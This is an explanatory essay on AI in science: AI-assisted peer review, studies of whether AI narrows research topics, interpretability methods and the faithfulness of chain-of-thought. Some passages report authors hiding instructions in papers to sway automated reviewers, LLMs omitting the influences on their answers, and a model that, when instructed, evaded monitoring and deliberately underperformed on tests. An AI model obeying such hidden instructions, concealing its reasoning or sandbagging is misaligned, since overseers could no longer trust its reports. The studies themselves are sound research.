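A conference can also use AI without letting it rate papers. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, an LLM gave reviewers feedback on their reviews, and 27% of those who received it revised them. NeurIPS (2026) designed a trial that randomly assigns volunteers to review each paper unaided, with an LLM and little guidance, or with an LLM and structured guidance. Senior researchers assess the reviews without knowing which method produced them, which makes the comparison fairer than a survey in which everyone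 knows which reviews came from an AI.

### Writing for the automated judge

Authors who expect a model to judge their paper have a reason to write in a style it scores highly. If editors then accept more papers written that way, other authors will copy that style, and later models may learn it from the published papers.

Baumann and colleagues showed that rewriting a paper for an AI reviewer can raise its score. They gave an LLM 60 papers with their AI reviews and asked it to rewrite the text without running new experiments. This cost about 25 cents a paper. Across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10. A rewrite by a GPT model usually raised Claude's score too, so authors wouldn't need to know which model would review their paper. The rewritten papers were also 6.5% more similar to one another.

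The rewrites mostly added cautious words such as "may" and emphatic ones such as "robust". The more substantial changes were mostly invented interpretations that the experiments didn't support. Baumann and colleagues conclude that the scores rose without any improvement in the science. Asking human reviewers to score both versions would have been a stronger test, because clearer writing can make a paper better even if the results stay the same.

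Some authors already hide instructions in their papers that ask automated reviewers for a positive review. Conferences reject papers for this, but they generally allow authors to use AI to improve their writing. ICML (2026) offered authors AI feedback before its submission deadline, and authors received it for about 4,500 papers. The organisers did not show the feedback to reviewers. But if reviewers use a similar model, authors who follow the feedback will be adapting their papers to that model's preferences, whether they mean to or not.

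The evidence for the full loop is incomplete. The rewriting experiment shows that authors could raise their scores, and the hidden instructions show that some try to. Neither shows that rewritten papers are accepted more often or that authors are changing their style in response.

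## Whether AI use narrows what science studies

If a model's preferences affect which ideas scientists pursue and which papers journals accept, they should eventually affect the range of topics whole fields study. Researchers have looked for this effect in databases of millions of papers. One study of 41.3 million papers found that those using AI cover a narrower range of topics than the rest, but this is weaker evidence of narrowing than it sounds, and some other results seem to suggest the opposite.

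### Why AI favours data-rich problems

Messeri and Crockett warn of a *monoculture of knowing*, in which questions and methods that suit AI crowd out the others in a field. Scientists in that field may then have an *illusion of exploratory breadth*, believing they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those they can test with AI.

AI use can narrow what science studies without anyone intending it. Suppose thousands of pupils wear sleep trackers that record every minute of the night, while nobody records the wages that pupils lose when school ends later. A team with an AI model can write a paper from the tracker data within weeks. A team studying lost wages has to start by interviewing families, and its paper may come out three years later. This gives doctoral students a reason to choose sleep over wages as a topic.

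Economists call this the *streetlight effect*, after the man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) also describes a *stepping-on-toes effect*, in which researchers with similar tools converge on the same ideas and duplicate one another's work.

AI can also draw scientists towards neglected problems. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study by Hill and Stein of what happened after the protein-structure system AlphaFold2 supplied missing structural data. Basic research on proteins whose structures had been unavailable increased relative to research on proteins whose structures scientists already knew.

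### Forty-one million papers

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to read titles and abstracts and identify papers that use AI. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Experts independently labelled a sample of 1,320 papers, and the model scored 0.875 out of 1 against their labels on F1, a measure that combines the share of flagged papers that really used AI with the share of AI papers that the model found.

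Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. They also became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

To measure how much ground a group of papers covers, Hao and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. These work like map coordinates, so papers on similar subjects end up close together. The researchers drew 1,000 papers at random, averaged their coordinates to find the group's centre, or *centroid*, and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper. They call this distance *knowledge extent*:

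$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{knowledge extent} = \max_{1 \le i \le n} \lVert p_i - c \rVert$$

Here $p_i$ is the position of paper $i$ and $c$ is the centroid. In each discipline, they repeated the procedure 1,000 times for AI papers and 1,000 times for other papers. The median knowledge extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. The abstract describes this as a shrinking "collective volume" of topics, but the 4.63% figure compares two distances and isn't the share of topics that AI has eliminated.

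Hao and colleagues also measured how often papers that cite the same original work cite each other. This *follow-on engagement* is the share of possible citations among those papers that were actually made. If ten papers cite an original, there are 45 pairs in which one could cite the other, and if nine pairs do, engagement is 20%. Engagement was 22% lower when the original was an AI paper, which in this example would mean about seven pairs instead of nine.

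Citations were also spread less evenly among AI papers, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754, compared with 0.690 for other papers. A coefficient of 0 would mean that every paper received the same number of citations, and a coefficient close to 1 would mean that one paper received nearly all of them.

The papers that cite a single AI paper cover 3.46% more ground, on average, than those that cite a single non-AI paper, so an AI paper doesn't seem to confine later researchers to a smaller area. Hao and colleagues conclude that the narrowing comes instead from researchers who use AI crowding around the same popular problems without engaging with one another's work, a pattern they call "lonely crowds".

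Lower engagement could also be a sign of breadth. If a geologist, a cardiologist and a chemist all cite the same paper on image recognition, they have little reason to cite one another. Hao and colleagues' data support this reading, because pairs of papers that share a reference but don't cite each other are typically 18% farther apart than pairs that do.

As evidence of duplication, they point out that the *closest* pairs of papers without a citation between them are far closer together than the closest pairs with one. But their sample contained about ten times as many pairs without a citation, so the closest of those would probably be closer by chance. Two teams working on the same problem at the same time also can't easily cite each other.

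### How one paper can change the result

Knowledge extent depends on the single farthest paper in each sample. To see why this matters, imagine that each paper's subject is a point on a line, and compare three small groups:

| Group | Positions | Centroid | Knowledge extent | Average distance from centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine papers, evenly spread | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5 | 4 | 2.2 |
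| Eight on one subject and an outlier | 5 (eight times), 14 | 6 | 8 | 1.8 |
| The same eight without the outlier | 5 (eight times) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The second group has twice the knowledge extent of the first, although eight of its nine papers are about the same subject. Removing the ninth paper reduces the group's extent from 8 to 0. Knowledge extent can therefore grow while most researchers converge on one subject, or shrink because a few outlying papers are missing.

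Sampling 1,000 papers at a time doesn't remove the problem. If one paper in 1,000 is a far outlier, about 63% of samples will contain at least one, so the median sample will too. If only one in 3,000 is that far out, about 28% of samples will contain one, so the median sample won't. Two groups could therefore have quite different median extents even if 99.9% of their papers were equally varied. A paper could also be an outlier because the database put it in the wrong discipline.

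Hao and colleagues partly address this by also measuring entropy, which is high when papers are spread evenly over the map and low when most sit in a few areas. A single outlier hardly affects entropy, which was also lower for AI papers. Their other checks, which used a different measure of distance and reduced the 768 dimensions to 135, gave consistent results but don't address the dependence on one extreme paper.

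Another problem affects both extent and entropy. The classifier recognises AI papers from their titles and abstracts, and the embedding model uses the same text to place them on the map. AI papers share terms such as "neural network", which may bring two of them closer together even if one is about skin cancer and the other about asteroids. Papers that mention electron microscopes would probably also be less spread out on the map than papers that don't. Comparing AI with other widely used methods would help show whether AI is unusual.

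### What the AI users would have studied otherwise

Even with a perfect measure of breadth, comparing AI papers with non-AI papers would not show how science with AI differs from science without it. In a hypothetical field with 100 topics and 1,000 teams, for example, 100 teams might use AI and all work on the 20 topics with the most data.

| What happened | Teams on each data-rich topic | Teams on each other topic |
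|---|---|---|
| AI users already worked on data-rich topics | 10 | 10 |
| AI users came evenly from all 100 topics | 14 | 9 |

In both cases, the AI teams cover 20 topics and the remaining teams cover all 100, so AI research looks equally narrow. But AI drew researchers away from other topics only in the second case. If the AI users had worked faster and published more on the same topics, AI papers would also look narrow, even though no one had abandoned a question.

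Hao and colleagues' findings on careers show how much such comparisons can depend on who adopts AI. They matched scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers with others who had received similar numbers of citations by then. By the tenth year, the AI users received 24% more citations a year than their matches, a much smaller gap than the nearly fivefold difference between all users and non-users. The two comparisons cover different scientists and career stages, so selection may not fully explain why the gaps differ so much. Tracking matched scientists' topics before and after they adopted AI would be a better test of narrowing. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully identify a causal link between AI adoption and scientific impact.

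They did test the proposed mechanism. For each topic, they counted how often titles and abstracts used words such as "data" and "dataset", and compared this with the share of papers using AI. The correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.36 between 2015 and 2022 and 0.43 since 2023. AI use was almost uncorrelated with a topic's funding or earlier citations.

This supports the streetlight effect, but counting the word "data" is a crude way to measure how much data a topic has. Among topics where papers mentioned data equally often, AI papers still covered a narrower range than other papers, so an attraction to data-rich topics can't be the whole explanation.

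Much of the "AI" in the study is also older than the tools that now worry people. The most common methods included support vector machines, logistic regression and principal component analysis, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1901. The effects are in the same direction for papers published since 2023, but Hao and colleagues consider those results preliminary. The classifier also can't detect when a scientist got a research question from ChatGPT and didn't mention it in the abstract. The study therefore provides more evidence about what Messeri and Crockett call Quants, which analyse data, than about Oracles, which suggest what to investigate.

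### Whether LLM users read more widely

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied LLMs directly, but measured references rather than research topics. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted to three archives between January 2018 and June 2024 and checked the abstracts for signs of LLM-written text. They then compared each author's papers before and after the first such sign, using similar authors who showed none as a control group.

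After adopting LLMs, authors posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the archive. They were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer and had slightly fewer citations. These citation patterns are some evidence against the concern, prompted by Algaba and colleagues' test of AI-suggested references, that LLMs lead everyone to the same famous papers.

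Kusumegi and colleagues also studied reading separately from writing. In February 2023, Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine, Bing. They had records of 246 million visits to papers in one of the archives, including which search engine had sent the reader, and compared how Bing users' reading changed with how Google users' reading changed over the same period. Bing users opened books 26% more often than the change among Google users would predict, and also opened newer and less-cited papers. But the chatbot may have attracted new users to Bing who already had different reading habits.

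Both comparisons come closer than Hao and colleagues' to showing what AI changes, because they cover behaviour before and after, but Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have identified the cause. For example, a researcher might start using an LLM because she is moving into an unfamiliar field, where she would cite different work anyway.

Individual scientists can also read more widely while their field narrows. Suppose three teams each cite five papers, with no overlap, for a total of 15. If an LLM helps every team find the same eight papers to cite instead, each team cites more papers but the total falls to eight. The shift towards less-cited papers suggests that this isn't happening on a large scale, but Kusumegi and colleagues didn't measure the variety of topics that whole fields study.

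Online journals led to a similar dispute. In 2008 the sociologist James Evans, who also worked on the study by Hao and colleagues, reported in *Electronic publication and the narrowing of science and scholarship* that as more journal issues became available online, researchers cited newer articles and concentrated their citations on fewer of them. He suggested that researchers come across work they weren't looking for when they browse printed volumes, while online searches lead them quickly to the prevailing view.

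The next year, Vincent Larivière, Yves Gingras and Éric Archambault challenged this in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, which found that citations had been spreading over more papers. Both findings could be true, because Evans estimated the effect of online access with other factors held constant, whereas his critics measured the overall trend. Online access might have slowed that trend without reversing it.

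Evans took a shift towards newer references as a sign of narrowing, while Kusumegi and colleagues count it as a sign of diversity. The shift can mean that researchers have discovered obscure recent work, or that they have stopped reading older work. For LLM users, the increase in citations to books makes discovery the somewhat more plausible explanation.

### Few topics, unusual combinations

Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, examined a broader range of subjects than Hao and colleagues, including the social sciences and humanities. They had an LLM read the abstracts of 227 million works and list the methods used in each. In most of the 46 fields, the five most common topics made up a larger share of AI papers than of other papers, by about 20 percentage points.

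This result agrees with that of Hao and colleagues and doesn't depend on the distance to one extreme paper. But it also comes from comparing AI papers with the rest, and both studies took their papers from the same database, OpenAlex. OpenAlex's topic labels can also describe methods. Hao and colleagues report that "Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition" is one of the most prominent labels for AI papers in medicine, so two papers on different diseases could count as the same topic because both use image recognition.

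Searching abstracts also misses much of the AI use in science. In a sample of about 348,000 papers from the journal *PLOS ONE*, Castro-Torres and colleagues identified AI methods in 7.6% of full texts but only 2.1% of abstracts. Some of the extra cases may be false positives, but the gap suggests that many papers these studies treat as non-AI do use AI. The studies may therefore be comparing papers that mention AI in their abstracts with all other papers.

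Castro-Torres and colleagues found higher retraction rates among AI papers in the social sciences and most health sciences. In dentistry, for example, they estimated 0.92 retractions per 1,000 AI papers and 0.44 per 1,000 papers using other methods. In the physical sciences and engineering, AI papers had the highest rate in only four of 17 fields. Retractions measure unreliable work rather than narrowing, but the two could be related. Paper mills, which sell fake papers, can produce many similar ones from a template. The publisher Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 papers in 2023 after finding that people had manipulated its review process. If AI is a popular theme for paper mills, their papers could increase both the retraction rate and the concentration of topics.

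Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, which analyses about 1.1 million papers published between 2004 and 2024. AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth of their field for *recombinant novelty*, which is high when a paper cites journals or conferences that are rarely cited together. They were also 5.0 points more likely to have *object novelty*, which means that a paper's title or abstract introduces a phrase that later papers reuse.

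The first result doesn't contradict the evidence of concentration. If a thousand papers each combined cell biology with computer vision, every one would cite an unusual mixture of journals, but together they could cover a very narrow range of topics. Ding and colleagues themselves warn that this kind of novelty may be largely mechanical, since anyone who applies an AI method to biology has to cite both literatures. Castro-Torres and colleagues' figures support that interpretation. Almost 75% of AI papers cited computer science, compared with under 30% of other papers, but in most fields AI papers were no more likely to cite other outside subjects.

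Studies conflict more directly over whether AI papers start anything new. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers have lower disruption scores, meaning that later papers citing them are more likely to also cite the earlier work they built on. Hao and colleagues take this as evidence that AI develops existing fields and seldom opens new ones. That conclusion is too simple if Ding and colleagues are right that AI papers introduce more new phrases.

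The evidence from phrases is fragile, however. Before any adjustment, 20.6% of AI papers introduced a phrase that others reused, compared with 22.4% of non-AI papers. The result reversed when Ding and colleagues adjusted for factors such as field, year and the number of phrases in the abstract. These adjustments are reasonable, since a longer abstract has more chances to include a new phrase, but the finding depends on them. A new phrase may also be only the name of a new algorithm.

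How scientists use AI also seems to matter. After adjustment, papers that modified an AI model for a particular problem were 10.2 percentage points more likely than non-AI papers to introduce a phrase that later papers reused, while papers that applied an existing model were 2.3 percentage points more likely. The school team is applying an existing model, because it gives its data to a ready-made agent.

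### Whether better AI would explore more

All this evidence comes from papers published by early 2025, so it provides little information about agents that can propose a question and investigate it themselves. Economists have used theoretical models to study how the direction of research might change as AI improves.

The economist Joshua Gans treats AI as a tool that interpolates, filling gaps between things people already know. If researchers know how pupils do when school starts at eight and at nine, a modest AI might predict how they would do at half past eight. It would be much less help in predicting what would happen if schools abolished fixed hours. Bazzichi and colleagues summarise two of his 2025 papers, which both find that weak or moderate AI favours incremental research, while sufficiently capable AI favours more novel work.

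These invented numbers show how such a reversal can happen. A scientist chooses the question with the larger gain, which is its value minus the cost of answering it.

| | Gain from a nearby question (value 3) | Gain from a distant question (value 8) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 − 2 = 1 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| Weak AI | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| Strong AI | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 8 − 3 = 5 |

Weak AI reduces the work needed to answer the nearby question but not the distant one, so the scientist switches to the nearby question. Strong AI also reduces the work needed to answer the distant question, so she switches back. If this is roughly right, the narrowing that Hao and colleagues report could be a feature of AI's early stages.

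Bazzichi and colleagues built a model of competing firms in which the opposite pattern can occur. The firms create new knowledge by combining existing ideas. Combining very different ideas is riskier but brings a larger reward, and AI helps most with these distant combinations. At first, automating more research tasks therefore encourages firms to try them. But AI also speeds up competitors' innovation, which shortens the time a firm can profit from an invention before another firm replaces it. Under some conditions, automation beyond a certain level makes firms return to safer, incremental research.

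The two models disagree mainly because Gans's result comes from what AI can do, while Bazzichi and colleagues' comes from how competitors respond. The second model is about commercial research, and a university scientist doesn't lose a monopoly when someone improves on her paper. But someone else might still publish first, and a strong enough fear of this could push her towards quick projects even if AI made ambitious ones easier. Neither model measures how large these effects are in practice.

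More exploration isn't always better. In Gans's model, highly capable AI can slow growth by encouraging researchers to spread out, which leaves existing areas thinly studied. Hao and colleagues found that subfields with a wider knowledge extent had about as many citations per paper as narrower ones, and that breadth had almost no correlation with disruption scores. They also accept that several teams working on the same problem can check one another's results. But citations and disruption scores describe only existing papers. If every team studies pupils' sleep because trackers are available, neither measure will reflect the lack of research on the pupils' lost wages.

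## Interpretability: what it can expose and what it cannot

Suppose the school team trains a model to predict which pupils will develop low mood, and it is right about most of them. The team would still want to know whether the model relies on sleep, family income or something irrelevant, such as which version of the questionnaire a school used. The team has four main ways to find out. It can use a model simple enough to read, calculate how much each input contributed to an output, analyse a network's internal activity or, with an LLM, read the reasoning it writes down.

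### Models simple enough to read

An inherently interpretable model uses a short formula or list of rules to make predictions from meaningful variables, such as age or hours of sleep. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use such models for important decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. She reports that a model with three rules, which uses only age and the number of past crimes, is just as accurate. Entering more information also gives clerks more chances to make a mistake. If they mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one mistake in 130 is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%.

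Rudin also argues that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. Even a close copy can mislead people about how the original works. ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so the simple model could have matched the scores while using different inputs from COMPAS. Rudin's objection is about what COMPAS computes, not whether it treats people fairly.

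Rudin rejects the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful variables. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting those improved the predictions more than switching algorithms did.

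Her argument is weaker for images, text and protein sequences, where a single pixel or letter means little by itself. No three-rule model predicts the shape of a protein, for example. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and proposes building some interpretability into those networks. The school team could probably use a readable model for its questionnaires, but not for its diaries. A readable model can also mislead the team about causes, as the table of sleep and mood did.

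### Crediting an output to its inputs

An attribution method takes a model and one of its outputs and gives each input a number for how much it contributed. Many such methods use or approximate the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players. Let $N$ be the set of inputs and $v(S)$ the amount by which the output rises above a baseline when the model has only the inputs in $S$. The credit for input $i$ is

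$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The method adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order, records how much the output changes when it adds input $i$, and averages these changes.

Suppose every school with a later start also hired a counsellor, and no other school did. A model predicts pupils' wellbeing on a 100-point scale. Its prediction rises by the same 6 points whether its input includes a later start, a counsellor, or both.

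| Order in which the model receives the inputs | Credit to later start | Credit to counsellor |
|---|---|---|
| Later start, then counsellor | 6 | 0 |
| Counsellor, then later start | 0 | 6 |
| Average | 3 | 3 |

The credits would be the same whether the later start, the counsellor or both had helped the pupils. To find out which helped, the team would need schools that made only one of the changes.

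The credits may not describe the model correctly. Suppose the model uses only the start time and ignores the counsellor. To calculate the counsellor's contribution, the method has to fill in a start time. If it takes one from other schools with a counsellor, that time is always nine o'clock, and the counsellor still gets 3 points of credit. If it picks one at random from all schools, the later start gets all 6 points. Researchers use both versions. *Transformer models in genomics*, a review of AI models for DNA, warns that attributions are sensitive to the choice of baseline and to correlated inputs. Correlated inputs are very common in DNA because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together.

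### X-ray markings mistaken for disease

Attribution is more useful for catching *shortcut learning*, in which a model learns to use a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data but not reliably elsewhere. In 2020, several research groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained their own networks in the same way to find out what such systems had learned.

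Like the earlier groups, they took their positive and negative images from different places. The 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from scientific publications and websites, while the other 112,120 came from one American hospital. A network could therefore classify an image correctly by recognising its source.

The networks did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then made *saliency maps*, which show attributions as highlighted areas of an image. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the markers that radiographers use to label the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between the sources.

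To check this, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the positive image's marker and fell for the other. The change was significantly larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

The drop in performance showed that something was wrong, and the maps helped to identify it. Testing at new hospitals would not have caught every shortcut, because some work everywhere. The networks could recognise a patient's sex at any hospital, so if COVID-19 were more common among men in both datasets, a network could use sex as a clue and still pass the test. A simpler model, a logistic regression, lost just as much performance at new hospitals, but its inputs were 1,024 features from another network, so it wasn't readable in Rudin's sense.

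*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes how to look for shortcuts in the data before anyone builds a diagnostic model. The researchers trained "detectives", networks that each recognise one type of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness. If a detective can tell positive images from negative ones, the shortcut is present. The researchers found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method can only find shortcuts that someone has thought to test for.

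### Saliency maps that barely change

Some saliency maps look convincing but reveal almost nothing about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned. Maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, barely changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained model. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the test because their maps changed when the weights were randomized.

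Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels but did no better than chance on new images. Some saliency methods still produced maps that highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit. Anyone who judged these maps by eye could have concluded that the network recognised digits.

Later research found problems with the randomisation test itself. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score because it looks different every time. They also show that a faithful map should stay partly the same when researchers randomise only the upper layers. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, that surface can't affect the output, whatever the upper layers do. In a different test, which measures how the output changes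 when parts of an image are covered, Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that Guided Backpropagation also passed a modified randomisation test, in which each image contained several objects and only one determined the label.

Researchers still don't agree on a test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient, though Binder and colleagues' results suggest that even a good method can do badly on them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI, reports that the results of tests that cover parts of the image can depend on how large the covered areas are, what replaces them, and whether researchers measure confidence in the predicted class or the correct one.

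A team can check whether a particular map is right by changing the highlighted feature and seeing whether the output changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

### Looking inside the network

Other methods analyse the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output, called activations. A single unit in the network often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for combinations that correspond to one concept each. A common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations $x$ from a long list of features:

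$$x \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the pattern of activity that represents feature $j$, and $z_j$ measures how active the feature is. For any one input, nearly all the $z_j$ are zero. People or LLMs then look at the inputs that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "binding site".

*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes such an autoencoder for a model trained on protein sequences. GPT-5 wrote a biological description for each of the autoencoder's 16,384 features. *RumiFold* (2026) compared the features of another protein model with annotations in Swiss-Prot, a protein database. Only 13.7% qualified for a label, compared with 1.1% for an untrained autoencoder. The remaining features might represent biology that no one has described yet, or nothing at all. An LLM asked to describe a feature will usually produce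 something plausible in either case. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the standard way of scoring descriptions does not separate the LLM's skill at writing them from how interpretable the feature is.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, so they could count how many each autoencoder found. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, three of the four designs found only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The autoencoders still reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, which researchers might have taken as a sign of success.

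Korznikov and colleagues then studied real LLMs, comparing fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed important parts at random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the trained ones scored 0.90. When the researchers used the features to edit what the LLM had stored, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the LLM itself and found that, in many settings, its features looked about as interpretable as those from a trained LLM.

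Given these results, a high interpretability score is weak evidence that a network uses the features someone has found. The protein studies may be more reliable. Both used a design called TopK, which found 43% of the features in the artificial data, and *RumiFold*'s autoencoder did much better than the untrained one. But TopK tended to miss rare features, which may be the ones a scientist most wants to find.

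Researchers can bias the results further through how they choose features to study. *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* warns that researchers who select features because they match existing annotations will see more interpretable biology than the network contains. They will also be less likely to discover anything new, which is another form of the streetlight effect.

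Looking inside a network can also reveal what it hasn't learned. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, examined two models trained on gene activity in single cells. Both contained organised information about which genes and proteins work together, but very little about which genes control others. Even with data from several tissues, the test for knowledge of this control succeeded for only 5 of 48 transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. Biologists therefore have reason to be cautious about using these models to predict the effect of disabling a gene, even if the models classify cells well.

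### Discoveries that began inside a model

Interpretability has also led to new findings, like the conjecture about knots that mathematicians later proved. *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements* (da Silva, Karollus and colleagues, 2025) studied models that predict missing letters in a DNA sequence. It changed one letter at a time and measured how the model's predictions for the other letters changed. If two distant positions strongly affect each other's predictions, they may touch when the RNA copied from the DNA folds. The method revealed previously unknown RNA structures, which laboratory experiments confirmed.

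A possible biomarker for Alzheimer's disease is less certain. The AI interpretability company Goodfire studied a model that detects the disease from DNA fragments in blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that nine internal features accounted for most of the model's performance, and that all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. Researchers had already linked Alzheimer's to chemical marks on DNA, but not to fragment length.

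Goodfire then built a simple classifier from 11 measures of fragment length and tested it on 25 people from a different study. Given one person with Alzheimer's and one without, it would rank the pair correctly about 78% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 56% to 95%. Goodfire acknowledges that the classifier may be detecting how the samples were collected instead of the disease. That would be the same kind of mistake as relying on the X-ray markers, and it could recur in a larger study if the samples differed in the same way.

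Testing a method on a question with a known answer also helps. *Interpretable prediction of DNA replication origins in S. cerevisiae* analysed a DNA model and recovered the sequence pattern already known to mark where yeast starts copying its DNA. This result gives some reason to trust the method on a less familiar organism.

### What an LLM writes about its reasoning

Many LLMs write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. These steps are much easier to read than a list of 16,384 features. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, but an LLM can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its answer.

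Researchers test whether a model's explanation is faithful by adding a known influence on its answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) gave LLMs example questions in which the correct option was always (A). The LLMs then chose (A) more often on new questions, but gave reasons that didn't mention the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

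These models are now old, and they could easily use the hints without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that LLMs had more difficulty hiding their reasoning when a task was too hard to do without writing it out. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence of how an LLM solved a long calculation than of whether a small bias affected its choice. A preference for one defensible analysis over another is more like a small bias, so a chain of thought is less useful to the school team.

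Recent models may also reveal less. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that misbehaviour was harder to detect from GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card called this decrease in *monitorability* "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote and less likely to include incriminating information. When told to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught.

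OpenAI notes that its findings come largely from tests that instructed Astra to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary text, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. But monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to the model card passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models that don't depend on the chain of thought.

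A model's reasoning can be less monitorable without being less faithful overall, since the model could omit misbehaviour and still describe its arithmetic accurately. Changes in model design might affect both. Fortune (2026) describes concern about Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run data through the same layers several times, so they can do more computation without writing anything. The experts it interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

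### Whether explanations help people reject wrong answers

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if people act on it, and several experiments suggest they often don't. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI advice came from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw maps of what the model relied on, which could have revealed the bias. Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time.

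| Advice | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 |
| Normal model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased advice, and this improvement was not statistically significant. The true benefit could be somewhat larger, but the explanations clearly did not solve the problem.

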